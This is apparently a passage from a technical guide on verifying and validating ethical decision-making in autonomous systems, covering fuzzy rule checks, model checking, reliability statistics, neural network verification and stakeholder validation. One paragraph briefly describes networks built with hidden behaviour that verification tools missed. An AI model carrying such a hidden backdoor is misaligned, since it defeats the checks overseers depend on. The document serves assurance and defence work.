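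Two rules applying at once is not necessarily a fault, because the robot can choose the action with the highest degree, and trying later may be a sensible compromise. But an assessor can't accept the 15-state graph as evidence that the principles never conflict. The graph also needs starting states in which labels overlap. With the membership functions above, each input has five possible sets of labels: low alone, medium alone, high alone, low with medium, and medium with high. The two inputs therefore give 25 starting states instead of nine. In seven of them, an autonomy rule and a nonmaleficence rule support different actions. The designers should state which action they want in each of the seven, and how high a degree must be before a rule counts, since a degree of 0.01 hardly matters.

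A later repair to the rules caused a conflict even without overlapping labels. After comparing the rules with what stakeholders expected, Dyoub and Lisi added an input for the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. In the revised net, low risk leads to accepting the patient's refusal, and severe long-term consequences lead to trying again now. A patient with a mild illness and a good mental condition, but severe long-term consequences, triggers both rules. The revised net also has redundant rules. For example, one rule accepts a refusal whenever the risk is low, so a second rule that accepts it when the risk is low and the consequences are minor is unnecessary.

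*fEDM+* does not report repeating the structural checks after this repair, and Dyoub and Lisi leave automating them to future work. A certifier should insist on automation, because people easily skip manual checks after a small change. The number of states also grows quickly. Ten inputs with five labels each would give nearly ten million starting states, which is manageable for a computer but too many to check by hand.

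### Checking a fuzzy controller over its whole range

The graph shows which rules can apply, but not whether the final number falls above or below a threshold. For a small controller, an engineer can prove this with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so one calculation covers every reading in a range.

The smoke controller described earlier turns a reading *s* into a degree *h* = (*s* − 2)/4, calculates danger = 0.8*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*), and closes the route if the danger is at least 0.5. Suppose the route must close for every reading from 4.5 to 6 and stay open for every reading from 2 to 3.5.

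For readings from 4.5 to 6, *h* is between 0.625 and 1. The first part of the formula is then between 0.5 and 0.8, and the second between 0 and 0.075. The danger is therefore between 0.5 and 0.875, so the route always closes, which proves half of the requirement for infinitely many possible readings.

For readings from 2 to 3.5, *h* lies between 0 and 0.375. The first part lies between 0 and 0.3 and the second between 0.125 and 0.2, so the calculated danger lies between 0.125 and 0.5. The upper end reaches the threshold, so the proof fails, even though the true maximum is only 0.425. This happens because the calculation combines the highest *h* in one part with the lowest *h* in the other, although each reading has only one value of *h*. Splitting the range at 2.75 solves the problem. The calculated danger is then at most 0.35 in the lower half and 0.4625 in the upper half, so the route stays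 open in both.

A failed interval check therefore leaves the property unproved but doesn't show that there is an error. If repeated splitting still leaves a small range unproved, the engineer has found either the decision boundary, which is at 4.0 here, or a real error.

Four inputs, each split into 20 ranges, give 160,000 combinations. A computer can check these in seconds, whereas exhaustively testing four smoke sensors would take years. Ten inputs split the same way would give about ten trillion combinations, so the method suits small controllers best.

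Engineers can also prove that a design tolerates noise. The version with two thresholds closes the route at a reading of about 4.33 and reopens it below about 3.67, a gap of about 0.67. If the sensor's error never exceeds 0.3 in either direction, readings at a constant smoke level differ by at most 0.6, so they can't cross both thresholds and the route can't keep closing and reopening. This proof depends on the limit of 0.3. Normally distributed errors have no strict limit, so engineers can only calculate how often the route would close and reopen.

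The result also depends on details that a list of rules may leave out, such as how the controller combines conditions. If two conditions are true to degrees 0.6 and 0.5, a controller that takes the lower value gets 0.5, while one that multiplies them gets 0.3. IEC 61131-7, the fuzzy control part of the international standard for programmable industrial controllers, defines a common language for stating these choices along with the membership functions and rules, so the assessor has an exact description to check. The standard covers how to write and exchange fuzzy programs, so following it does not show that a controller is safe.

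An assessor should also recalculate some of the numbers independently. In *ff4ERA*'s worked example, three of the membership degrees do not match the paper's membership functions. For instance, for a blood pressure rating of 7, its table gives "medium" a degree of 1, but the function gives 0. Checking only the rules would miss this kind of mistake.

### Model checking an agent's reasoning

Some ethical components are agents that hold beliefs, pursue goals and select plans. Engineers can verify their reasoning by model checking, in which a program checks every possible run of a system for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds such a run, it outputs the run as a counterexample. If it checks them all and finds none, the property is proved for that model.

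Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied this to decisions by unmanned aircraft. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes how their agent, ETHAN, works. In exceptional circumstances, a planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. An ethical policy ranks the plans by the principles they would violate. The model checker verified that ETHAN chooses to violate a principle only if every other available plan is worse.

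This property is useful in the burning train example, where every option may lead to deaths. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts it with the more common approach of judging each choice as either ethical or unethical, which gives no guidance when all the options are bad.

Such a proof can cover every combination of labels. With three plans and four principles, each plan can have any of 16 sets of labels, which makes 4,096 combinations. The proof then holds for any planner, even one that uses machine learning, but it assumes that the planner labels its plans correctly. If the planner overlooks people in a tunnel, the agent can follow the policy and still choose a plan that endangers them.

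Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the rescue robot described earlier to verify its decisions. Their model places a robot and two simulated humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. This gives four possible combinations per step, so the model checker has to consider 1,024 sequences over five steps. For each action, the robot predicts the outcome for each human and itself, scoring a safe outcome as 0, a collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10. It gives the humans' scores priority over its own.

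| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its target | Proved |
| The humans never fall into the hole | Not proved, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human |
| If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in | Proved for each human |

The last result does not cover the dilemma of choosing between two people when the robot can reach either. The robot's first move in the model always took it to the same corner, so whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole blocked the way to one of them. Dennis and colleagues point this out, and add that a different way of choosing between equally good moves would have changed the outcome. When the physical robot faced this dilemma, it often saved neither person.

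Dennis and colleagues also verified a different program from the one that drove the physical robot. The robot ran a Python program that chose actions by a weighted sum, while the verified program was a new Java version that was closer to the original written description. Later work has reduced this gap. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends an agent language whose model checker, AJPF, examines the same code that the agent will run. The check happens beforehand, so it does not slow the agent down. Makers who prefer another language may have other options, since *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes model checkers for several languages.

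In 2019, Paul Bremner and colleagues verified the ethical reasoning in a robot's controller. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, also prove that the robot ranks its options consistently. For instance, if it prefers option A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. A reasonable-looking rule can break this requirement. Suppose the plant controller compares two exits by expected deaths if these differ by at least two, and otherwise picks the shorter route:

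| Exit | Expected deaths | Length of route |
|---|---|---|
| West | 5 | 90 metres |
| North | 6 | 60 metres |
| East | 7 | 30 metres |

The controller chooses north over west and east over north, because each pair differs by only one death and the chosen route is shorter. But it chooses west over east, because they differ by two deaths. These choices form a cycle, so the exit it selects depends on the order in which it compares them. Testing with only two exits would never reveal this. A consistent alternative is to find the exit with the fewest expected deaths, keep every exit with fewer than two deaths more than that, and pick the shortest of those routes. In this example, the controller would choose north.

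### Proofs about beliefs

The proofs for the rescue robot and ETHAN concern what an agent believes and chooses, not what happens to people. If a sensor wrongly reports that a corridor is clear, the controller can satisfy every proved property and still send workers into smoke. Even Bremner and colleagues' proof about ranking assumes that certain facts about distance hold in the real world.

Dennis and colleagues explain that they needed a finite number of states, whereas the original experiment took place in the physical world, where the number may be infinite. Fisher answers more broadly that verifying an agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, and that engineers must deal with its sensors and motors separately. This answer is good but incomplete. A proof about decisions lets an investigator rule out one possible cause of an accident, and it remains useful after engineers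 upgrade the sensors.

Proving that a controller makes the right decision when its beliefs are true does not give the certifier a failure rate. Suppose the proof depends on five beliefs, and each is independently false in 3% of emergencies. At least one belief will then be false in about 14% of emergencies. If any false belief can lead to a dangerous decision, the controller could fail in all of these, which is worse than even SIL 1 allows. The maker therefore has to support each belief with separate evidence, such as measured error rates for the smoke sensors and the positioning system.

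### What to hand the assessor

An assessor should be able to repeat the proof without the maker's help. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, set a good example by publishing the files needed to verify Bremner and colleagues' robot. For a plant controller, the maker should supply:

- the exact version of the rules, membership functions and calculation methods, with a way to confirm that the installed program matches them
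- each property in formal notation, with a translation that a fire safety manager can understand
- every assumption about the inputs and surroundings, with the evidence for it
- the checking software's version, settings and full output, including the number of states it explored
- the properties that failed, and what the designers changed as a result

The assessor must then check whether the proof is empty, meaning that it is formally correct but shows little about the real controller. One common cause is a condition that never occurs. For example, "If all exits are blocked, the controller sounds the plain alarm" is automatically true in a model where the exits can't all be blocked. The assessor can test for this by using the model checker to search for a run in which all exits are blocked. Other warning signs are inputs that always have a single label, a model written separately from the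 installed program, and rules that have changed since the proof.

The assessor can also test the verification by deliberately introducing errors. The assessor deletes the rule for the most severely ill patients, reverses a threshold or swaps two entries in the ethical policy, and runs the verification again. If the proof still succeeds, it does not depend on the part the assessor broke, so the maker can't use it as evidence that this part is correct.

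## Gathering evidence for learned and simulation-based components

Nobody can prove that a digital twin predicts real fires correctly, and proofs about trained networks usually cover only small changes to particular inputs. The maker therefore has to test these components and work out what failure rate the results support. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on whether the component works continuously or only in emergencies.

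### How much testing a claim needs

If a component controls machinery continuously and fails dangerously at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability that it runs *t* hours without such a failure is e^(−*λt*). The maker needs a test long enough that a component exactly at the permitted limit would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*λt*) to 0.05 gives *t* = (ln 20)/*λ*, or about 3/*λ*. For a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the upper limit of SIL 3 for continuous functions, the test takes about 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take nearly three and a half years.

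For a function that acts only in emergencies, engineers count demands instead of hours. If the function fails with probability *p* each time, it handles *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up:

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Upper limit of | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
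| Below 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 29,956 |

An evacuation controller belongs in this table, so its case is far more promising than a continuous controller's. If each simulated fire lasts ten minutes, 299 fires take about 50 hours and 2,995 take about three weeks.

"95% confidence" means that a component at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of passing, not that the tested component has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. A good component can still fail the test. One that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. A maker who wants to allow for one failure can plan a test of 473 demands, but has to choose that number beforehand.

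Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this kind of evidence. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Finding and repairing faults does not shorten the wait enough. Extrapolating from the improvement seen in six programs, they calculated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

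*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the original.

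Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that rarely has to act and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a test takes a tenth of a second and real inputs arrive once a month, 16 days of testing could be enough even for their extreme target. An evacuation controller that acts once in several years is close to this exception, but the hard part is judging whether its ethical decisions are right. Butler and Finelli add that the tester must check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

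According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who only follow a standard when they could also measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. This argument applies well to an evacuation controller, for which the tests at SIL 1 and SIL 2 are feasible.

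### Choosing the demands and defining a failure

The numbers in the table hold only if the test fires occur in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose a controller fails in one of every 1,000 single fires but in half of all double fires, and 2% of real fires are double. It fails in about 1.1% of fires overall, slightly too often for SIL 2. A test of 299 fires in the true proportions would expose it 96% of the time. If the scenario writers make only 0.2% of the test fires double, the controller has a 55% chance of passing.

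Real plants have too few fires to establish these proportions precisely. The maker can estimate them from insurance records, near misses and the hazard analysis, then repeat the calculation with two, five and ten times as many double fires. If the claim holds only for the most favourable mix, an assessor should reject it.

The demands must also be independent. A maker could produce 299 fires from 30 floor layouts by moving each fire a few metres. If these small moves never change the outcome, the test contains only 30 independent demands and supports no more than the SIL 1 limit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. Salako and Zhao found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*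 (2022) that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because a component with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test.

The tester also needs to know what counts as a failure. For advice on exits, here are three possible definitions:

- The advice leads to more deaths than a plain alarm would.
- Another available exit would have led to fewer deaths.
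- The advice sends somebody on a route more dangerous than the one they would otherwise have taken.

If five people die with the best exit, six with the chosen exit and nine with the plain alarm, the controller passes under the first definition and fails under the second. The totals aren't enough to determine whether it passes under the third. The people responsible for the ethical requirements therefore have to choose a definition before the test.

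Evaluators must also establish what would have happened with each exit. They should use a more detailed fire model built by other people, because the controller always chooses the exit with the best result in its own digital twin and would never fail a test based on that twin. If the detailed model needs ten hours for each of four options, 299 fires take about 12,000 hours of computing, or five days on 100 computers, and 2,995 fires take 50 days on the same computers. Even then, the result shows how often the controller's choices match those of the detailed model, which may be wrong about real fires.

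### What earlier knowledge can add

Bayesian methods combine test results with the assessor's earlier beliefs, expressed as a prior distribution over possible failure probabilities. The simplest prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, after *k* failure-free demands, the probability of handling the next *m* without a failure is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1). A controller that has passed 299 test fires has a 94% chance of handling the next 20 correctly and a 50% chance of handling the next 300.

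However, no evidence supports that particular prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method that requires much less from the assessor, who states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of a few ranges, such as below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Among the priors that fit these statements, the method then finds the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

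The cautious method requires much more testing. Claiming a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly requires 4,602 failure-free demands under the simple prior, and 46,861 under the cautious method with the three ranges above and the same probabilities. If one failure occurs during the test, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320, assuming the repair has not improved the software. For some prior beliefs, no number of further successes can support the claim after a single failure.

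Strong evidence from another source can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure before testing that a component has no faults, and makes no other assumption. After 299 failure-free demands, Salako and Muhammad's formula for software that may be free of faults puts the chance of any failure in the next 20 at no more than about 1.8%, compared with 6.25% under the simple prior. A proof about a short table of rules might justify the initial 50%, but it is hard to see what would justify it for a large neural network or a fire simulation. A single failure would also show that the component has faults, and without further information about how serious they are, the worst-case probability of future success would fall to zero.

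### Why single runs cannot rank the options

In the burning-train scenario, Trentesaux and Karnouskos simulated each stopping point once and obtained six casualties at the tunnel's end and seven 300 metres beyond it. A binomial model gives a rough idea of how much such counts vary by chance. It treats each of the 90 passengers as dying independently with the same probability, here about 6.5/90, or 7%. The number of casualties in one run then has a variance of 90 × 0.072 × 0.928, or about 6. The difference between two runs has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is about 3.5.

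A difference of one casualty is therefore far within the noise. Even if the two stopping points were equally good, single runs would differ by at least one casualty nearly nine times in ten. The same estimate for other pairs of options gives a mixed picture:

| Comparison | Difference in casualties | Standard deviation of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train: tunnel's end or 300 m beyond | 1 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
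| Train: tunnel's end or stop at once | 21 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Plant: west door or plain alarm | 4 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Plant: west door or east door | 20 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

A ratio above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Single runs are enough to show that the simulated train should not stop immediately and that the workers should not go east, but not that the westward advice is better than a plain alarm, which was the reason for having the controller in the plant. About six runs of each option would probably settle that question. For the train's two later stopping points, the maker would need about 95 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one casualty at the usual 5% significance level.

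The binomial model is crude because it assumes that passengers die independently, when one blocked door can trap a whole group. If they died in groups of five, the variance would be five times as large, the 95 runs would become nearly 500, and even the case against stopping immediately would weaken to a ratio of 1.9. However, passengers near the fire face more risk than the rest, which makes the total number of deaths vary less than the model assumes. The tester can also reduce the noise by starting every option from the same positions and random choices, so that much of the variation cancels out when the options are compared.

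With enough simulation runs, a maker can detect a difference of a tenth of a casualty between two options, but the model's errors are likely to be much larger than that. When two options come out nearly equal, it makes more sense to choose between them by a rule people agreed on beforehand, such as preferring the place that ambulances can reach.

### Validating the digital twin

Running a simulation many times averages out random variation but doesn't correct wrong assumptions. Fire engineers, for example, compare the time people need to get out with the time the route stays usable. If workers hesitate for 30 seconds and then walk 84 metres to the west door at 1.2 metres a second, they need 100 seconds, so they escape if smoke closes the route after 120 seconds. They would be too late if they hesitated for a minute, which brings the total to 130 seconds, or if they hesitated for 30 seconds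 but thin smoke slowed them to 0.9 metres a second, which brings it to 123. The fire could also grow faster than assumed. In the standard growth curves, a "fast" fire reaches a given heat output in half the time a "medium" fire takes. If the 120 seconds is for a medium fire, and smoke from a fast fire spreads correspondingly faster, the route closes after about a minute.

None of these changes is extreme, and each affects all the workers at once, so the maker should vary the assumptions as well as the random numbers. Testing three values each for hesitation, walking speed, fire growth and the share of workers who follow the advice gives 81 combinations. With four options and 50 runs of each, one fire takes 16,200 simulations, or four and a half hours at one second each. If the west door is best in 79 of the 81 combinations, the recommendation is robust. If it is best in only 45, the controller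 should have that result before it makes any announcement, and its designers must decide whether it then sounds the plain alarm or picks the exit whose worst result is least bad. This is an ethical choice, so someone should be responsible for it and record the reason in writing.

The tester also has to compare the twin with reality. An evacuation drill can show whether people walk at the speeds and queue in the places the twin predicts, provided the maker writes the predictions down first. Drills have no smoke and little fear, so they cannot validate behaviour in a real fire. Burn tests and records of past fires help validate the predicted spread of heat and smoke. Nobody can test the casualty figures directly, so the maker can validate only the individual parts of the calculation that produces them.

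Physical tests can also reveal faults that nobody thought of simulating. For *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving golf cart in a simulator and then on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, the image classifier often labelled a panel with a picture of a car as a "bed", probably because of the white space around the car. After a single brake command, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, and its laser scanner missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot. None of these problems had appeared in the simulator. The small laboratory caused other problems, because the team had to scale down distances and speeds. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that engineers must first establish how far they can trust the simulation environment, since even expected results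 are weak evidence if the environment is untrustworthy.

Finally, the twin has to finish its simulations in time. Running four options 50 times each within ten seconds on 16 processors leaves 0.8 seconds per run. A fire model that takes hours is too slow, so the plant has to use a simplified one. Validation must cover that simplified model, with the time steps, number of runs and deadline it will have in service. A maker could instead train a neural network to imitate the detailed model, which would be fast enough, but would then need evidence about the network too.

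### Proofs about neural networks

A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. For an image, the distance might be a change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel. Verification software calculates the range of values each layer can produce from these inputs, much as interval arithmetic did for the smoke controller, and splits the problem into smaller cases if the ranges become too wide. The proof is complete if the correct answer's score always stays above the others. The software may also find a counterexample, which is an input within the stated distance that changes the answer.

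*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how verification tools performed on small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set by training. Three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within about two minutes per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

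Another set of networks, closer to what a plant might use, estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values recorded over time. Seven tools settled all 62 questions, some of which concerned monotonicity, meaning that the output moves in the expected direction when an input rises. A plant's operator could ask for a proof that, within stated ranges, higher heat readings never make its classifier less likely to report a fire. Such a proof would be useful, and it is feasible for a network of this size.

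Image classifiers are much harder to verify. The best tool settled 38 of 60 questions, which were chosen to include very difficult ones. One of the networks, trained to make such proofs easier, classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the tool could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels would alter the correct answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. The photographs are a standard research set unrelated to fires, but the results show that a network can be provably stable for some pictures and still wrong about many others.

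The permitted changes can also be tiny. In one benchmark, an indoor camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 questions. A camera on a factory wall shakes more than that whenever a truck passes, so an assessor should always convert the mathematical distance into physical terms before accepting a proof.

The tools also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, the winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the tool in fourth place gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, even though its developers relied on AI to write it. An assessor can guard against such errors by requiring two independent tools to agree and by running any counterexample through the network. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

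A correct proof may not apply to the installed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verification tools check a network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas the installed network rounds. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when the calculations are done in a particular order or at a particular precision, and all the tools they tested missed it. Even in a network with no deliberately hidden behaviour, rounding can change the answer when two scores are close.

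General-purpose tools that check the actual program do not yet solve the rounding problem. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), most results from seven such tools were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. For now, the maker can keep the hardware and software unchanged, measure how much rounding changes the scores, and prove that the correct answer wins by more than that amount. Measurements may miss the largest possible rounding error, so this is good supporting evidence but not a complete proof. For small networks, the maker can also use arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal places, whose rounding errors engineers can bound.

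### Unfamiliar inputs and doubtful answers

A proof about inputs near the training examples does not cover unfamiliar inputs. Designers can add a detector that measures how far each input lies from the training data and passes unfamiliar cases to a fallback. Separate limits on each sensor can miss unusual combinations of readings. Suppose heat and smoke readings usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. Heat two standard deviations above average and smoke two below are each fairly ordinary, but the combination is very unusual. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlation, is 8.9 for this combination and only 2.1 when both readings are two standard deviations above average.

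Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but may also make it miss real novelties. A detector that checks one input every second and flags 1% of ordinary inputs raises 864 false alarms a day. To measure how well it detects novelties at a given threshold, a tester can remove one kind of event from the training data, such as all steam leaks, retrain the system and see whether the detector flags the leaks as unfamiliar. Repeating this for every recorded kind of event gives a detection rate, but that rate may not hold for kinds that nobody has recorded.

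Two simultaneous fires are a good test for the plant. Each zone may produce readings that the detector has processed many times, so the detector has to examine the zones together. If it examined them one at a time, it would flag nothing unusual.

Conformal prediction shows how uncertain a classifier is by replacing its single answer with a list that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The designers run the classifier on, say, 99 new cases and record the probability it gave to the correct answer in each. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 95th. If that value is 20%, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 20%. An event rated 55% "one fire", 30% "two fires" and 15% "steam leak" then produces the list "one fire or two fires", and the controller should look for an exit acceptable in both cases.

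The 95% rate is an average, and it holds only while new events resemble those 99 cases. If double fires make up 5% of events, the list could contain the right answer in only 40% of double fires and 98% of other events, and still reach 95% overall. The method would then be least reliable in the emergencies the plant bought the controller to handle. Testers should therefore report the rate separately for each important kind of event.

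Designers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This catches errors that differ between the networks, but networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake with high confidence. The spread of results from a digital twin has the same weakness, because it reflects only the assumptions varied between runs.

Detecting that the network is uncertain is useful only if the system can then do something safer. The plant can sound the plain alarm, and the train can follow its improved fixed rule. The tester should count the whole sequence, including the fallback, as one demand. Otherwise a maker could report a low failure rate that covers only the cases in which the network was confident.

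### Matching the evidence to the component

A single controller may contain several of these components, and an assessor should ask for different evidence about each:

| Component | Most useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that reads sensors | Proofs of robustness and monotonicity, plus new test cases | The proved ranges may be too narrow, and rounding may change close results |
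| Network that interprets camera images | Tests on scenes from the actual plant, plus a detector for unfamiliar inputs | The scenes may resemble the training data too closely, and the network may be confidently wrong |
| Digital twin | Repeated runs, varied assumptions, and predictions checked against drills and fire data | All the runs may share an error, and drills leave out smoke and fear |
| Whole evacuation controller | Failure-free demands in realistic proportions, with an independent judge | The mix of fires may be wrong, near-copies may count as separate tests, and the judge may be wrong |
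| Continuous control of dangerous machinery | A verified safety monitor, since test hours support only modest claims | Long operation in easy conditions reveals little about rare ones |

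## Checking that the decisions are ethically acceptable

Suppose the plant controller has passed every test. It obeys its rules, its digital twin predicts fires well, and it reliably picks the lawful exit with the fewest expected deaths. The workers may still object when they learn that those beside the east door get the longest walk in every fire. Their objection is to the requirement, which the software implements correctly. Validation should reveal such objections before there is a fire. It is difficult because people disagree, so the tester must decide whose judgement counts and how much disagreement a decision may cause and still pass.

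### Asking ethicists

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a program that derives moral principles from ethicists' judgements (Anderson and Anderson, *GenEth*, 2014). An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, says which is better, and scores how far each one satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm. The program then searches for the most general principle that fits all the judgements. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a duty or use a finer scale. This process helps a divided panel find out whether its members recognise different duties, score them differently or give them different weights.

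To evaluate the principles, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%. No answer that differed from the program's had a majority, and the Andersons see this as a consensus on all 28 questions.

The consensus is weaker than it looks. About 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 85% (95 of 112 answers). The 17 dissenting answers concerned 11 questions, with at most two dissenters each, so six questions had exactly two. On those six, the outside ethicists split two to two, and only the project's ethicist gave the program a majority.

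Disagreement was greatest over whether to try again to persuade a patient who refuses treatment, which is also the dilemma of Dyoub and Lisi's care robot. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, but they expect few such cases in practice. In *Toward ensuring ethical behavior from autonomous systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), they argue that people agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another.

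Ethicists might plausibly agree that a system should alert staff to a motionless worker, but they are unlikely to agree on whom it should endanger. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) wrote formal rules for utilitarianism, deontology and the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect but never as a means. When they applied the rules to an invented dilemma about a drone, the three theories gave conflicting judgements. A panel of ethicists can tell a maker which considerations matter and which arguments are poor, but it cannot consent to a risk on the workers' behalf.

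### Asking the public and the workforce

A survey can show how widely people hold a view, which five ethicists cannot. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts GenEth with the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website that collected tens of millions of answers about whom a driverless car should hit. The design of such a survey influences the answers. Bonnemains and colleagues point out that the site sorts potential victims into categories such as young or old and athletic or obese, so visitors choose on those grounds. On average, visitors preferred to spare the young. A car that followed this preference would break the German rule against weighing people by personal characteristics, so a survey result needs a legal check before anyone uses it as a standard.

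Surveys and laboratory tests also rely heavily on stock dilemmas. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), simulated dilemmas are the most popular way to evaluate ethical machines, and the most common is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley can take one of two tracks. Each choice in that problem has a certain outcome, whereas a controller responding to a fire has only estimates. People may forgive a reasonable estimate that proves wrong, but not a message that hid a known risk from them.

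Workers bear the risk and know which doors people actually use. Directive 89/391/EEC already requires employers to consult them or their representatives on health and safety, including the effects of new technology. But workers also know where in the building they will be, so they may favour decisions that protect their own area, and 30 people at one end can outvote seven at the other. Some may also hesitate to criticise a system their employer has paid for, so their answers should go to someone outside the company.

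A tester can separate principle from self-interest by asking each worker twice whether a rule is acceptable, first without saying where in the plant they would be and then with their real workplace. If the people near the east door accept the rule at first and then reject it, they may be protecting themselves, or they may have noticed an unfair burden. In both cases, the designers know which workers' concerns to investigate. The questions should also make clear that a machine will make the decision. Bonnemains and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's view of a choice in a trolley problem depended on whether a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot made it.

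### Three profiles for one robot

Dyoub and Lisi test their care robot against three profiles at once, representing the standards of a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. Each profile specifies the expected action at each level of risk, the ranking of the moral principles, and how closely the robot must match the profile.

For the match on actions, Dyoub and Lisi compare the degree of support that the robot gives each action with the profile's expectation. When a profile expects a single action, their formula reduces to the degree the robot gives that action. In the published example, a patient's risk of harm is 63.1% and the robot decides to try again immediately:

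| Profile | Expected action | Score | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | Try again later | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Clinician | Try again now | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Ethics board | Try again later | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The robot therefore failed all three profiles, even though it took exactly the action expected under the clinician's profile. To fix this, Dyoub and Lisi raise the certainty factors of two rules, from 0.9 to 0.95 for trying now and from 0.7 to 0.9 for trying later. If the scores rise in proportion, the clinician's becomes 0.855, just enough to pass, and the other two become 0.63, still too low. The robot then passes the whole comparison of actions, because the framework only requires each decision to pass one profile.

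The patient gets the same treatment as before. The designers raised the certainty factors until one judge was satisfied, although no expert had become more confident in the rules. They propose the same kind of change for the case of a mildly ill patient, where the robot's support for accepting the refusal was 0.64 and the advocate's profile required more than 0.70.

The robot must also respect the profile's ranking of principles. The advocate ranks autonomy first, beneficence second and nonmaleficence third, which makes three pairs to check. The rules that lead to "try again now" carry equal weight for beneficence and nonmaleficence and none for autonomy, so only one pair is satisfied and the score is 0.33. The advocate's profile requires 0.75. When the risk is 90%, even the advocate expects the robot to try again now, but the robot would still fail the advocate's profile for doing so. A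 stakeholder who cares most about autonomy can make an exception for emergencies without contradiction, and the profile needs a way to record that exception.

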